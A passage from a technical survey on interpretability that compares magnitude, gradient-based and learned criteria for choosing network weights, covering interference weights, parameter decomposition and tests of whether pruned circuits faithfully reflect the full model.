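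The scores evidently helped by setting a good density for each layer, not by identifying good individual weights. This is clearest for magnitude. Before training, the layers differ systematically only in the spread of their random weights, and magnitude pruning keeps a larger fraction of the weights in layers with a larger spread. When every layer had the same spread, magnitude did no better than random pruning. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, add that shuffling barely changes the distribution of the weights that remain in each layer.

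By contrast, shuffling a mask chosen by magnitude after training lowers accuracy. SNIP and SynFlow also became more accurate, and more sensitive to shuffling, when applied later in training. So the failure before training is not a reason to reject these scores for interpreting a trained model, but it does mean that a score can beat random pruning without identifying any important weights.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, went further and corrupted the data used to choose the mask, with random labels and scrambled pixels. They then trained the resulting subnetworks on the real data. The subnetworks did as well as before, even those from the lottery-ticket procedure with a reset to the initial weights. Su and colleagues therefore dropped the scores altogether. In a ResNet with $L$ layers, they kept a share of layer $l$ proportional to

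$$(L-l+1)^2 + (L-l+1),$$

with a fixed share of 30% for the final linear layer, and chose the weights within each layer at random. Earlier layers keep more of their weights under this formula. They called the results *random tickets*. The accuracies below are for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, where the full network reaches 94.62%.

| Weights removed | 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket, reset to initial weights | 92.61 | 91.37 | 88.92 |
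| SNIP | 92.81 | 91.20 | 87.94 |
| GraSP | 92.79 | 91.80 | 89.21 |
| Random ticket | 92.97 | 91.60 | 89.10 |
| Magnitude, keeping the trained weights | 94.14 | 93.02 | 90.83 |

The last row comes from *learning-rate rewinding*, in which the remaining weights keep their trained values and only the learning-rate schedule restarts. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes it as a variant of the lottery-ticket procedure without the reset. With this method, the placement of the trained values and the data used to choose the mask do affect accuracy. When Su and colleagues shuffled the trained values among the remaining connections of each layer, accuracy at 90% sparsity fell from 94.14% to 92.38%, about the level of the lottery ticket. When they instead used half the data to choose the mask, it fell from 94.14% to 93.01%.

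Random tickets seem to contradict Frankle and Carbin, whose tickets needed their exact starting values, but the difference is probably due to the setting. Frankle and Carbin's clearest results come from small networks, where subnetworks are already stable at the start. The later work on rewinding found that the advantage disappears in standard larger networks. The result can also depend on the type of network. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), which studies networks with a probability distribution for each weight, finds that winning tickets outperform random ones and that both the mask and the initial weights contribute.

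Interpretability researchers can use the shuffling test almost unchanged. If a circuit of individual weights performs a behaviour, a mask that keeps the same number of weights in each layer but at random positions should perform it much worse. Without this control, a good result may be due only to how many weights the circuit keeps in each layer.

### Learned masks and gradual cuts

Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, attribute the poor results of scores such as SNIP to their first-order approximation, which ignores interactions between weights. They measured how well each score achieved its own aim in an untrained VGG-16. SNIP should keep the loss close to that of the full network, and GraSP should keep the gradient large. At high sparsity, both often did worse on these measures than lottery tickets, and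 plain magnitude could beat them too.

Their alternative trains the network briefly, freezes the weights, and learns a gate for each weight, much as mask-learning methods for circuits do. The gates are trained to minimise the KL divergence between the subnetwork's outputs and the full network's. The subnetwork is then trained as usual. The results are for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 1.44% of the weights kept.

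| Method | Test accuracy | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude with rewinding | 80.90% | 3,058 epochs |
| Learned mask | 80.26% | 320 epochs |
| SynFlow | 70.18% | 161 epochs |
| SNIP | 67.73% | 160 epochs |
| GraSP | 62.59% | 160 epochs |

Magnitude does very well here, but only over many rounds of pruning, with training in between so that the remaining weights can adapt. With 0.7% of the weights kept, the learned mask was ahead, at 74.0% against 68.3%. Its masks also passed the shuffling test. When Arora and Teuscher instead trained gates to maximise GraSP's objective, they did so very well, but the subnetworks trained poorly, so the objective is at fault as well as the approximation.

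Senthil Kumar's experiments are closer to circuit research because they retrain language models on one behaviour at a time. The method ranks edges by an attribution score based on integrated gradients, removes a few, retrains the model, and repeats. For the smallest circuits, with 16 edges or fewer, other ways of reaching the same size did much worse.

| Route to 16 edges or fewer | Accuracy kept |
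|---|---|
| Many small cuts with retraining | 0.965 |
| Five cuts | 0.450 |
| One cut | 0.026 |
| Random mask | 0.001 |

So when very little of the network remains, retraining can't make up for a bad choice of what to keep. A random subnetwork with a tenth of the weights can relearn CIFAR-10, but a random set of 16 edges did not relearn even one behaviour in the 2,000 steps allowed. When the gradual procedure used a random ranking, the final circuits were typically 50 times larger, so the ranking matters a great deal at the size of a circuit. The controls compare attribution only with random and reversed rankings, so they don't show how well magnitude would have worked. And because the weights change during the procedure, the final circuit explains the retrained model, not the one Senthil Kumar started with.

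### Networks that change their connections during training

*Dynamic sparse training* keeps a network sparse from the start but lets its connections change. Every few hundred steps, it removes some active weights and activates the same number elsewhere. Nowak, Grooten and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them*, compared rules for the removal step in about 7,000 training runs, mostly on images. Each rule gives every active weight $w$, with gradient $g$, a score and keeps the weights with the highest scores.

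| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert w\rvert$ |
| SET | $\lvert w\rvert$, ranked separately for positive and negative weights |
| MEST | $\lvert w\rvert + \lambda\lvert g\rvert$ |
| SNIP | $\lvert w\rvert\cdot\lvert g\rvert$ |
| RSensitivity | $\lvert w\rvert / \lvert g\rvert$ |

The differences between criteria were usually small, but they grew when the network kept 20% or less of its weights. At those densities, magnitude had the best average rank, SET and MEST were not significantly different from it, and SNIP and RSensitivity were clearly worse. At higher densities, RSensitivity ranked best. Some results did not fit this pattern. For example, SNIP did well on VGG-16.

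This is the largest direct comparison in favour of magnitude over weight times gradient, and it fits the choice Gao and colleagues made for training their sparse transformers. But several features of the setting help magnitude. The gradient is noisy because it comes from only the latest training batch. A weight also needs to be useful later in training, not just at the current step, and a connection removed by mistake can return. The gradient-based rules did worst when the connections changed very often, which gives new weights little time to grow.

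RSensitivity's success at higher densities is not evidence for contribution either, because it divides by the gradient and so tends to keep large weights that have settled. SNIP tends to keep weights whose removal would change the loss. Nowak and colleagues compared the criteria at the first update, when the network was still identical for all of them, and confirmed that RSensitivity and SNIP remove quite different weights, whereas magnitude and SET remove nearly the same ones.

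### What pruned networks forget

Interpreters often study behaviours that are rare in the training data, and average accuracy is a poor measure of those. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) examined which classes and images suffer when magnitude pruning gradually removes weights during training. They trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed significantly relative to overall accuracy, and an image as affected if the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 unpruned ones. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images.

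| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy fell by only 4 points, but the relative accuracy of nearly two thirds of the classes changed. Some classes gained, though the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

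With 1,000 classes and a significance level of 0.05, about 50 would appear affected by chance, so the 68 found after light pruning are hardly more than noise. Rounding the weights to 16 bits, which left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.65%, gave 58 affected classes and 2,019 affected images. Heavy pruning has a far larger effect.

The affected images were difficult even for the unpruned network, which classified only 39.81% of them correctly. In a study with 85 participants, 43.55% of the affected images required a choice between very similar classes, compared with 8.9% of the other images. Many also showed several objects or had a wrong or inadequate label. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning harms the "long tail" of less frequent cases, partly because the affected images in a set of face photographs more often had rare attributes. But the ImageNet results mainly show that the affected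 images were difficult or ambiguous, not that they were rare.

In the sparse-autoencoder results reported earlier, by contrast, rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* suggests that frequent features share many weights, while rare ones rely on more separate weights that pruning is less likely to remove all at once. Both findings can be true, because a feature can survive in the activations even if later layers no longer use it well. Hooker and colleagues tested no criterion based on contribution, so their results are a reason for caution about average accuracy, but they don't show that another rule would protect rare behaviours.

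### What carries over to interpretability

A subnetwork that is accurate after retraining can learn the task, but its weights may not have performed the task before retraining. In the four-weight unit, the criteria choose pairs of weights of very different quality, but a little retraining by gradient descent makes every pair perfect.

| Pair kept | Chosen by | Error before retraining | Weights after retraining | Error after retraining |
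|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1, w_3$ | Magnitude | 4.00 | 2.99 and 0.50 | 0 |
| $w_3, w_4$ | Wanda | 5.29 | 1.22 and −0.52 | 0 |
| $w_1, w_2$ | Testing every pair | 0 | 3.0 and 0.4 | 0 |

Judged by the last column alone, any of the pairs will do, so the choice of criterion doesn't matter for compression. It does matter for interpretation, because the first two pairs reach the right output only with weights the original unit never had.

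Resetting the weights makes the problem worse because it discards the trained values that an interpreter wants to explain. A lottery ticket could solve the task by a different method from the full network and still count as a success. Even when retraining starts from the trained weights, networks with similar accuracy can differ internally. In DeiT-B, one of the vision models Zhang studied, the circuits for individual classes included a share of the nodes that was 3.75 percentage points larger after magnitude pruning than in the unpruned model, but only 1.46 points larger after pruning with Wanda.

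Magnitude's high rank in these experiments therefore does not carry over to finished models, whose remaining weights cannot adjust after the others are removed. The rules based on initial values do not carry over either, because they describe how training changed a weight rather than what the weight does on a given input.

The controls from pruning experiments also apply to interpretable subnetworks. Random masks, masks shuffled within each layer, reversed rankings and networks with random weights all test whether a criterion has found anything specific, and none requires retraining. Layer densities matter here too, so a fair comparison should either fix the number of weights kept in each layer or report how much of a criterion's advantage comes from choosing that number. The weights should stay at their trained values. The researcher should score the masks on new examples of the behaviour,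 at the density of a circuit, because a comparison at 50% sparsity on general data could easily rank the criteria differently.

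## Magnitude compared with measured effect in trained language models

Most pruning experiments test what a network can relearn after losing weights. Two studies from 2026 instead measure the effect of removing single connections from a trained language model without retraining it. Other researchers question whether single weights are the right thing to measure.

### Superposition and interference weights

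A model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. This is called *superposition*.

Overlapping directions create accidental connections. The virtual weight between two components is the dot product of the direction $d_s$ that the source writes to and the direction $r_t$ that the target reads from:

$$V_{st} = d_s \cdot r_t.$$

This product is nonzero whenever the two directions are not at right angles, even if the components are unrelated. For random directions of length 1 in a residual stream with 256 dimensions, its typical size is $1/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.06$. With 4,096 possible targets, the largest virtual weight from one source would be about 0.23 by chance.

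*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies interference weights, the virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful, in a model small enough to measure them directly. The model is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. Its MLP units often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced them with a *transcoder*, a second network that reproduces the MLP's output using 4,096 features, few of which are active at once. The model has 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions). The connections between inputs, features and output logits form six families of virtual weights.

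| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logits, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to features, directly | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Input to logits, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to features, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, setting the attention of four heads | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the 2.9 million trained parameters. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model gives the same outputs as the original. But training could not adjust these 331 million numbers separately, because changing one trained parameter changes many virtual weights at once.

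### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight two scores. *Effectiveness* estimates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight, using a second-order formula closely related to the curvature scores described earlier. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \frac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

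where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. A large weight therefore has little effect if its source is rarely active, or if the rest of the model makes the target token very unlikely whenever the source is active.

*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. It is negative if the model predicts better without the weight. For the same kind of weight, the exact formula is

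$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}(j \text{ is correct})\big].$$

A smaller weight can matter far more than a larger one. When a source is active with $s = 1$, a weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0002, and a helpfulness of about −0.00009 if the token is never correct. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.1 has an effectiveness of 0.045, and a helpfulness of 0.035 if the token is correct 10% of the time.

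Rearranging the formula shows how harmful weights can survive training:

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathrm{KL}(w) - w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(w)$ is the exact divergence that effectiveness estimates. If training could adjust every virtual weight separately until its gradient was zero, helpfulness would equal the KL divergence, which is never negative, and no single weight would be harmful. Because the virtual weights share parameters, their gradients don't all reach zero. (Training also stopped while the loss was still falling.)

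The four-weight unit can illustrate both scores. Suppose the correct output is $2.0\,s$, the unit's actual output is $2.3\,s$, and the loss is the squared error. Effectiveness here corresponds to the squared change in the output when a weight is removed.

| | Magnitude | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 3.0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| $w_2$ | 0.4 | 4 | 2.80 |
| $w_3$ | 1.0 | 16 | 13.60 |
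| $w_4$ | 0.8 | 16 | 18.40 |

The largest weight, $w_1$, has the least effect and is the only harmful one, since removing it makes the output exactly right.

### When the largest weights mislead

Turner and colleagues found a similar case in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model has to complete with "E" after the token "IN". Among the direct connections from "IN" to the logits, the largest virtual weight leads to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so raising its probability can only make the prediction worse. The damage is small because other parts of the model keep "utions" unlikely. The weight is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

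Sorting the same weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top entries are also plausible upper-case endings. The median effectiveness is 10,000 times lower than the highest. Size alone shows little of this difference, since the median weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest.

In other parts of the model, magnitude works well. One feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights lead to the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European". These large weights are useful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

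Effectiveness only partly separates useful weights from harmful ones. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those weights down the list, but some of the most harmful weights remain among the helpful ones, because a weight can change the output a lot in the wrong direction.

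Large weights can also cancel each other out. One feature is active on line breaks in blocks of code, but its largest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text. Those positions have nearly the opposite effect through attention, so the direct and attention effects add up to an almost constant amount. The direct weights with the most effect are a small one from the line-break token and negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention detects the surrounding code, and the negative weights stop the feature from activating on the wrong kind of whitespace.

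### Removing weights from the whole model

Turner and colleagues compared the rankings across the whole model by removing virtual weights in order of effectiveness and measuring the cross-entropy loss on new text. The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing uniformly would give 8.32.

| Weights removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing weights by magnitude did far more damage at every density than removing them by measured effect. It was also worse within each family of weights, except for the negative weights from features to logits. The Chinese-text feature has sensible negative weights to logits, but one example isn't enough to explain the exception.

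This is strong evidence against identifying a circuit by picking the largest virtual weights. It is weaker evidence against selecting trained parameters by magnitude, because virtual weights are products of several matrices. The model was also trained without weight decay, so the best argument for magnitude would not apply to its parameters either.

Turner and colleagues also measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, and those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one, but there was no such consistent gap in magnitude.

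### Why a better score would not be enough

With 99% of the virtual weights removed, the expanded model has about as many weights as the original has parameters, but it performs much worse. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score for choosing weights would solve this, because even helpfulness, the most direct measure of a weight's importance, leaves too many weights.

They estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights over a billion tokens each. They needed this much text because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Averaged over tokens, 47.6% of the weights were helpful, or about 158 million in the whole model. Most of these help very little. The most helpful 2.43% of all weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original model's parameter count. Keeping 99% of the total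 helpfulness would take 13.6% of all weights, or 45 million. These figures add up effects measured one weight at a time, so removing many weights together could have a different result.

They therefore suspect that the problem is the *basis*, the set of components that the weights connect. Suppose 500 tokens end words, 1,000 tokens begin them, and the model has learned that tokens of the second kind follow tokens of the first. This rule takes 500,000 weights if each connects two individual tokens, and all of them are useful, so no score should remove them. Adding an intermediate component for "a word has just ended" reduces the number to 1,500.

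Some of the transcoder's features still respond to unrelated things, and a better transcoder might reduce the number of useful weights. But the connection from "IN" to "utions" does not involve the transcoder, so badly chosen features do not cause the interference in that example.

### Single weights in sparse and dense models

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ablated the trained weights themselves, sampling nonzero MLP weights from four models. Two are weight-sparse transformers: the Python model of Gao and colleagues and a model trained on simple stories. The other two are a dense version of the story model and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model.

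The thousandfold range of effects on the loss mentioned earlier appeared in all four models, including the sparse ones. Surviving magnitude selection during training is therefore weak evidence of how much a weight matters afterwards. One neuron in the sparse story model has 86 nonzero input weights, but the effects of 66 were below the measurement noise, leaving 20 to analyse. Some of the 66 may matter on other text, or in combination with other weights, since the test removed one weight at a time.

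The researchers also asked whether a short description could predict when a weight matters. For each weight, they gave a language model the passages where ablation changed the predictions most, and it wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as small computer programs. To test a description, they kept the weight only at the positions where the description applied:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{kept there}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{full}}}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}.$$

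A recovery of 1 means the weight is needed only at those positions. They then kept the weight only at the other positions, which should recover almost nothing. A description passed if the first recovery was at least 0.75, the second was at most 0.25, and the description applied to no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes descriptions that succeed by covering nearly every position.

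| Weights with a passing description | Same text | New text | Consistently, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most reliable. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract on the same work, gives a higher range of 17–35% for sparse models, which matches the result of the single test on new text.

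Measured effect helped identify which weights had a description. The dense models had hardly any weights whose removal raised the loss by at least 0.0001, but in the sparse models about a quarter of such weights passed the strict test. For example, one weight in the Python model matters only at the words "import" and "from". In a neuron that responds to numbers, different input weights handle numbers with one, two and three digits.

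The percentages depend on what the descriptions can express. For example, one weight in the quotation-mark circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. Descriptions of this weight based only on the current token failed, with a score of −0.98, but letting them use tokens up to eight positions back raised the score to 0.83. The pass rates also changed by up to 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the descriptions, though the order of the four models stayed the same. A passing description covers when a weight matters but not what it computes.

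### The case against single weights

The low pass rates in dense models would be expected if single weights are the wrong unit. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that a mechanism, such as the knowledge that the sky is blue, can be spread over many neurons and layers. They propose *parameter decomposition*, which writes all of a network's weights as a sum of components, each of which may contribute a little to every weight. The components should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few of them as possible.

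A matrix with four weights shows how this differs from masking:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose every input is a multiple of $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$. The first component alone handles multiples of $(1, 1)$, the second alone handles multiples of $(1, -1)$, and each outputs zero on the other's inputs. Each input therefore needs only one component but both nonzero weights. No mask can isolate the first component, because half of its entries are in places where the full matrix has a zero. Selecting weights by magnitude correctly keeps the two 2s, but it doesn't reveal that the matrix does two separate jobs.

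Braun and colleagues' method, APD, was expensive because every component was as large as the whole network. It also estimated importance from gradients, and researchers had to guess in advance how many components each input would use. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper method, SPD, which splits each weight matrix into *rank-one* pieces:

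$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

On an input $x$, piece $c$ computes the number $v_c \cdot x$ and outputs the direction $u_c$ multiplied by that number. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

### Measuring importance by partial removal

In SPD, a piece is unimportant for an input if removing any fraction of it leaves the output unchanged, whatever happens to the other unimportant pieces. A trained network estimates an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each piece. The original weights are then replaced with

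$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c(x) \le m_c \le 1,$$

and the output should stay the same for every permitted choice of the numbers $m_c$. A penalty keeps the importance values low. SPD can't test every combination, so it draws the $m_c$ at random.

This requirement is stricter than the usual test of a circuit, as the four-weight unit shows. Keeping only $w_1$ and $w_2$ reproduces the full unit's output of $2.3\,s$ because the contributions of $w_3$ and $w_4$ cancel. But removing only one of those two, or different fractions of each, would change the output, so both weights matter.

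| What happens to $w_3$ and $w_4$ | Error |
|---|---|
| Both removed | 0 |
| Each reduced by a random fraction | 2.67 on average |
| Only one removed | 16 |

By this standard all four weights are important, and the perfect pair is not an explanation of the full unit.

SPD worked well on toy networks whose mechanisms were known in advance. One of these networks computes 100 separate functions with 50 neurons, using several neurons for each function. SPD split this network's input matrix into 100 pieces, one for each function.

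Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their version, VPD, also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. It found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Keeping only those pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached that level after about 12% of its training, so the decomposition leaves out much of what the model learned.

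In the attention layer studied most closely, every query and key piece was spread over several heads. The largest query piece and the largest key piece were also needed most often, on over 96% of tokens. Together they direct attention to recent tokens. This fits the earlier argument that magnitude reflects average usefulness over all the data, although two pieces in one layer are weak evidence. Such general-purpose pieces would rank high for almost any behaviour.

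Testing the worst case can also make a circuit much larger. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the pieces behind this prediction, first removing everything else and then using random and worst-case removals.

| Probability of "her" | 6 pieces, simple search | 150 pieces, stricter search |
|---|---|---|
| Other pieces removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
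| Other pieces reduced at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Most damaging combination | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two understandable paths. One carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. But the small circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, partly because it leaves out computations that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many circuits found with learned masks have the same flaw, though they tested only their own pieces.

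It is unclear how strict the test should be. A search with enough steps can combine many tiny interference effects that would never add up in normal use. The full decomposition withstood about 20 search steps fairly well, with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, but the divergence rose to 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues would not require complete robustness, but they think a better decomposition could withstand more steps.

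### Smaller targets and larger models

A full decomposition takes a lot of computation, and someone interpreting a model may care about only one behaviour. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the mechanisms used on chosen inputs and leave the rest in one large remainder. Using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition, they extracted the pieces that the same four-layer model uses for CSS, a language for formatting web pages.

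They also tested their method on a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", two standard abbreviations in Python. After they swapped the output directions of two pairs of pieces, the model gave "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas, while its predictions on most other text barely changed. The decomposition had not been trained to make such swaps possible, so this is good evidence that the pieces correspond to real connections, although short, memorised phrases are an easy case. If a network has several mechanisms for the same task, the method may miss some of them.

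Larger models are harder to decompose. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. ASPD ties each piece of the matrix to a feature in the model's activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. To measure how coherent the pieces were, they showed a language model four examples on which a piece was active and one from another piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out, which guessing would get right 20% of the time.

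| Correct answers | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |

In Qwen-3-8B, removing ASPD pieces chosen to affect one feature was 6.7 times as specific to that feature as removing random pieces. With VPD, removing the chosen pieces was no more specific than removing random ones. But ASPD drops the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, so its pieces can be easier to describe without meeting VPD's standard of faithfulness.

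Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim object, more fundamentally, that a learned decomposition may reflect its own training objective as well as the model. Working with the raw weights of a sparse model avoids this problem, but few models are trained to be sparse. Parameter decomposition also still needs a selection rule. Turner and colleagues point out that the virtual weights between its components will contain interference too, so a large connection between two well-chosen components may still do nothing useful.

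## Testing whether the selected weights implement the behaviour

Whatever rule selects the weights, the usual evidence for a circuit is that it still performs the task when researchers ablate everything else. This is weak evidence if the search optimised for task performance, as learning a mask does, because the circuit may reach the right answers in a way the full network never does. Several checks can reveal this, and it makes sense to begin with the ones that need only a few extra runs.

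### Removing the circuit

The first test is to ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the network. This catches circuits that can do the task but that the network does not rely on. In the sparse models of Gao and colleagues, performance collapsed without the circuit. Removing a larger, more accurate circuit reduced performance only slightly more than removing a small one, which suggests that the small circuits already contain most of what the network depends on.

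The four-weight unit shows that a circuit can pass this test and still be incomplete. The full output is $2.3\,s$, and the pair $w_1, w_2$ reproduces it exactly. Removing the pair leaves $w_3$ and $w_4$, which cancel, so the output drops to zero. Removing only $w_3$ and $w_4$ does not change the output. The pair therefore looks both sufficient and necessary, although it leaves out the two largest contributions.

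A drop in performance also means little if removing other parts would cause the same drop. In five language models, Li and Subramani compared each task's circuit with those of five other tasks. They built some circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks and others from single MLP neurons. A task's circuit consists of the parts whose attribution scores were in the top 10% for at least half of 1,000 examples.

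| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost, compared with removing other tasks' circuits | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The same heads and MLP blocks recur across examples, but they are used in every task. The neurons are much more specific to their task, but so few of them recur that the task's circuit covers only a small part of the computation on any one example. Name completion was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

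Li and Subramani also tried a second attribution method. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method thus affected the circuit more than the choice of task, so the circuits used for comparison should come from the same method as the circuit under test.

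### Searching for a skill the model does not have

Removing a circuit does not show whether the search itself created the skill, as masking an untrained network can. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested this by searching for a circuit that should not exist. The models were two-layer sparse transformers trained on simple stories. The search was almost the same as Gao and colleagues', but used zero ablation instead of mean ablation. The resulting circuits looked interpretable, and on two of the three tasks they were smaller than those of a dense model, as Gao and colleagues had reported.

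One task was to complete prompts such as "when mia was at the park," with "she" for female names and "he" for male ones. Drori kept the prompts but changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. There was no reason for the full model to have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, equivalent to an accuracy above 95%. The loss covered the whole vocabulary, so the circuit had to make the correct word more likely than every other word.

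The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. This difference is some evidence that the real circuit uses a mechanism the model already had. But it also means that a 30-node circuit in this model would be weak evidence for a skill of similar difficulty. The threshold will differ for other models, tasks and replacement values, so researchers should run a nonsense task alongside each real one.

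### Comparing activations in the circuit and the full network

A circuit can also perform a real task by the wrong method. A researcher can check for this by comparing the selected nodes' activations on the same text in the full network and with everything else ablated.

Drori found large differences between circuits and the full model. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the query or key nodes that direct this attention, so its head attends equally to every token. The circuit therefore leaves out how the full model finds the name. It still gives the right pronoun because the nodes whose values the head copies are strongly active on names and barely active elsewhere.

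Some nodes even changed meaning between the circuit and the full model. One was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another detected questions in the circuit, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. An explanation based on the circuit's activations would have been wrong about what both nodes do in the full model.

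In ReLU networks, a simple version of this check counts the selected units that were inactive in the full network. Pruning can switch such units on. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 2 and −3, which sum to −1, so it outputs zero. If pruning removes the −3 contribution, the unit outputs 2 and can become part of the circuit, although it had no effect in the full network.

In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) counted these units in VGG-16, an image classifier. For each of 1,000 photographs, they looked for a *pathway*, a small set of neurons responsible for the network's response to that photograph. They chose the pathway either by pruning neurons while keeping the response the same or by selecting the neurons that contributed most to the response, and compared the two methods.

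Khakzar and colleagues designed a greedy pruning method to fail by having it always remove the least important neuron that was still active. When 10% of the neurons remained, about 69% of them had been inactive in the full network. This shows that the pruning objective permits such a selection, but not that pruning usually produces one. An existing method with trained gates did much better when all the gates started at 1, though about 8% of the neurons it selected had still been inactive. When the gates started at random values, the selected pathways matched the originally active neurons less closely.

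Khakzar and colleagues estimated each neuron's contribution either as activation times gradient or with integrated gradients from zero. Both methods give inactive neurons a score of zero, so a pathway of high-scoring neurons cannot contain any. To see what the pathways represented, they generated images that maximised the response when only the pathway was available. With 2% of the neurons kept, the contribution-based pathways for a photograph of figs produced images that still showed figs. The pruning-based pathways produced images close to noise, except when the gates had started at 1.

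This is direct evidence for choosing weights by contribution rather than by matching the output, but only for single photographs. Counting inactive units also works less well with activation functions such as GELU, whose outputs are rarely exactly zero.

### Freezing the normalisation layers

Normalisation can make a weak circuit look strong. Many transformers normalise the residual stream just before computing the logits. In the simplest version, the layer divides the vector $h$ by its root mean square:

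$$\hat h = \frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}.$$

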